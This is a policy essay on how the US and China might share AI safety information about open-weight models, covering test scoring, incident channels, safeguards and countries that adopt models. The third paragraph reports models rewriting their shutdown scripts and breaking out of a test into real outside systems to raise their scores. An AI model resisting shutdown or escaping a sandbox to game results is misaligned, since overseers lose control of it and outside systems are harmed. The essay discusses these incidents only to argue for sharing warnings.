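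CAISI has already published how many malicious hacking requests it used in testing, what they covered and how it scored the answers, while keeping the requests themselves private. But if a computer can score hacking attempts automatically, a developer can use even a public test to train a model to hack. Governments would be wise to share the scoring method more freely than a large supply of realistic targets.

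Incident warnings may be the easiest safety information for states to share. Once American and Chinese evaluators know that models sometimes rewrite their shutdown scripts, both can test for it. China's standards committee includes this behavior in its framework, along with a case in which models broke out of a test and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework doesn't name the companies, but its description fits the July break-in at Hugging Face. The committee could learn from that case because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published accounts of it.

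Safeguard techniques are harder to share. A method for filtering training data could make models safer everywhere, but a novice might learn what to study from the filter's list of specialist terms. Some safety measures also require advanced AI, as Blomquist and colleagues note, so a country with less advanced AI might receive the instructions but be unable to follow them.

The precedent of sharing locks for nuclear weapons applies to AI only until a model's weights are released. The Soviet government guarded its own weapons and wanted the locks to work. Anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards, including people whom neither government controls. Shared safety techniques are therefore most useful to developers who haven't released their weights yet.

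Rival states can check each other's claims about open models more easily than claims about nuclear weapons. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without sending inspectors to Beijing, and a Chinese laboratory could test an American open model without visiting the United States.

### Whether both countries need frontier open models

Hedlin argues that the United States should build open-weight models as capable as the best available, partly to make an agreement with China easier. For example, a joint rule that developers must wait six months before publishing the weights of a powerful new model would hurt Moonshot, which depends on open releases to attract users, but not Anthropic, which doesn't publish its models' weights. China could reasonably suspect that the rule was meant to hold back its industry. If American companies also had powerful open models to delay, both sides would give up something similar,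 and the proposal would be more credible.

He also thinks the United States is well placed to make such models safer because it has many researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. It could spread new safeguards quickly by including them in models that people want to download.

Releasing capable open models could spread dangerous abilities before states agree on a treaty, which might take years or never happen. If an American company released an open model as good at hacking as the best closed ones, defenders would have no time to prepare for it, compared with the 4 to 7 months that AISI estimates they have now. The release would also raise the baseline against which DeepSeek's policy compares its own models, so DeepSeek could publish stronger models with fewer checks.

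I think Hedlin is right that the burdens are unequal, but I am less convinced that the models need to be at the frontier. American companies could release open models about as capable as the best existing ones, which would give them something to lose from a delay and add much less risk than releasing frontier models. The two governments could also start with duties that burden both sides now, such as giving outside evaluators access before any major release, open or closed.

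### What the 2026 meetings produced

Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and the Chinese and US governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such steps could keep problems from escalating. The governments also created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and scheduled its next meeting for November. The official text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) doesn't mention open models or define an incident.

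If criminals in a third country retrained the open model GLM-5.2, ran it on rented computers and attacked American hospitals, the US government could call the Chinese government, but Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer, couldn't turn off the criminals' copy. The call would be more useful if Z.ai could help investigators recognize the model's behavior, or if China warned its own hospitals about the same attack. The two governments would need to agree in advance on who answers requests for help and how quickly.

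CAISI could handle the technical work for the United States. China's closest equivalent is the China AI Safety & Development Association, a group of universities, laboratories and think tanks that was launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. At the time, Concordia AI questioned how well the association could test models and what authority the government had given it.

Members of an international network of government AI institutes jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili. According to *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organizations contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Any government can use such a report without paying for its own, but neither the test nor the report obliges a developer to change a release.

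### Countries that mainly adopt models

Open weights give countries that can't train their own leading models some protection against decisions made elsewhere. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026) presents openness as a path to long-term independence. In June 2026, the US government restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, and GLM-5.2 came out one day later (*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*). A company in Senegal that lost the closed models could download a capable replacement almost immediately.

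Independence doesn't ensure safety, though. The company would also need tests in Wolof, staff to run them and warnings about newly discovered faults. The fund that the UN's advisory body proposed in 2024 could pay for these. According to Concordia AI, China's vice premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that AI must not become a "game for the rich". Participants at the New Delhi summit referred to a voluntary commons for technical resources but went no further.

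Adopting countries have received capable models for free but have little say over how developers test them. The US-China incident channel does little to change that. If the Chinese government tells the US government about a dangerous fault in Qwen, a health line in Dakar that runs on Qwen will learn of it only if one of the two governments passes the warning on.

The two governments could share such warnings with other countries after removing details that would help attackers. They could also pay institutes in those countries to test popular open models in local languages. A nurse in Dakar could then report a wrong dose to an institute whose staff understand the call, and the institute could send the finding to Alibaba with more authority than a five-person company has.
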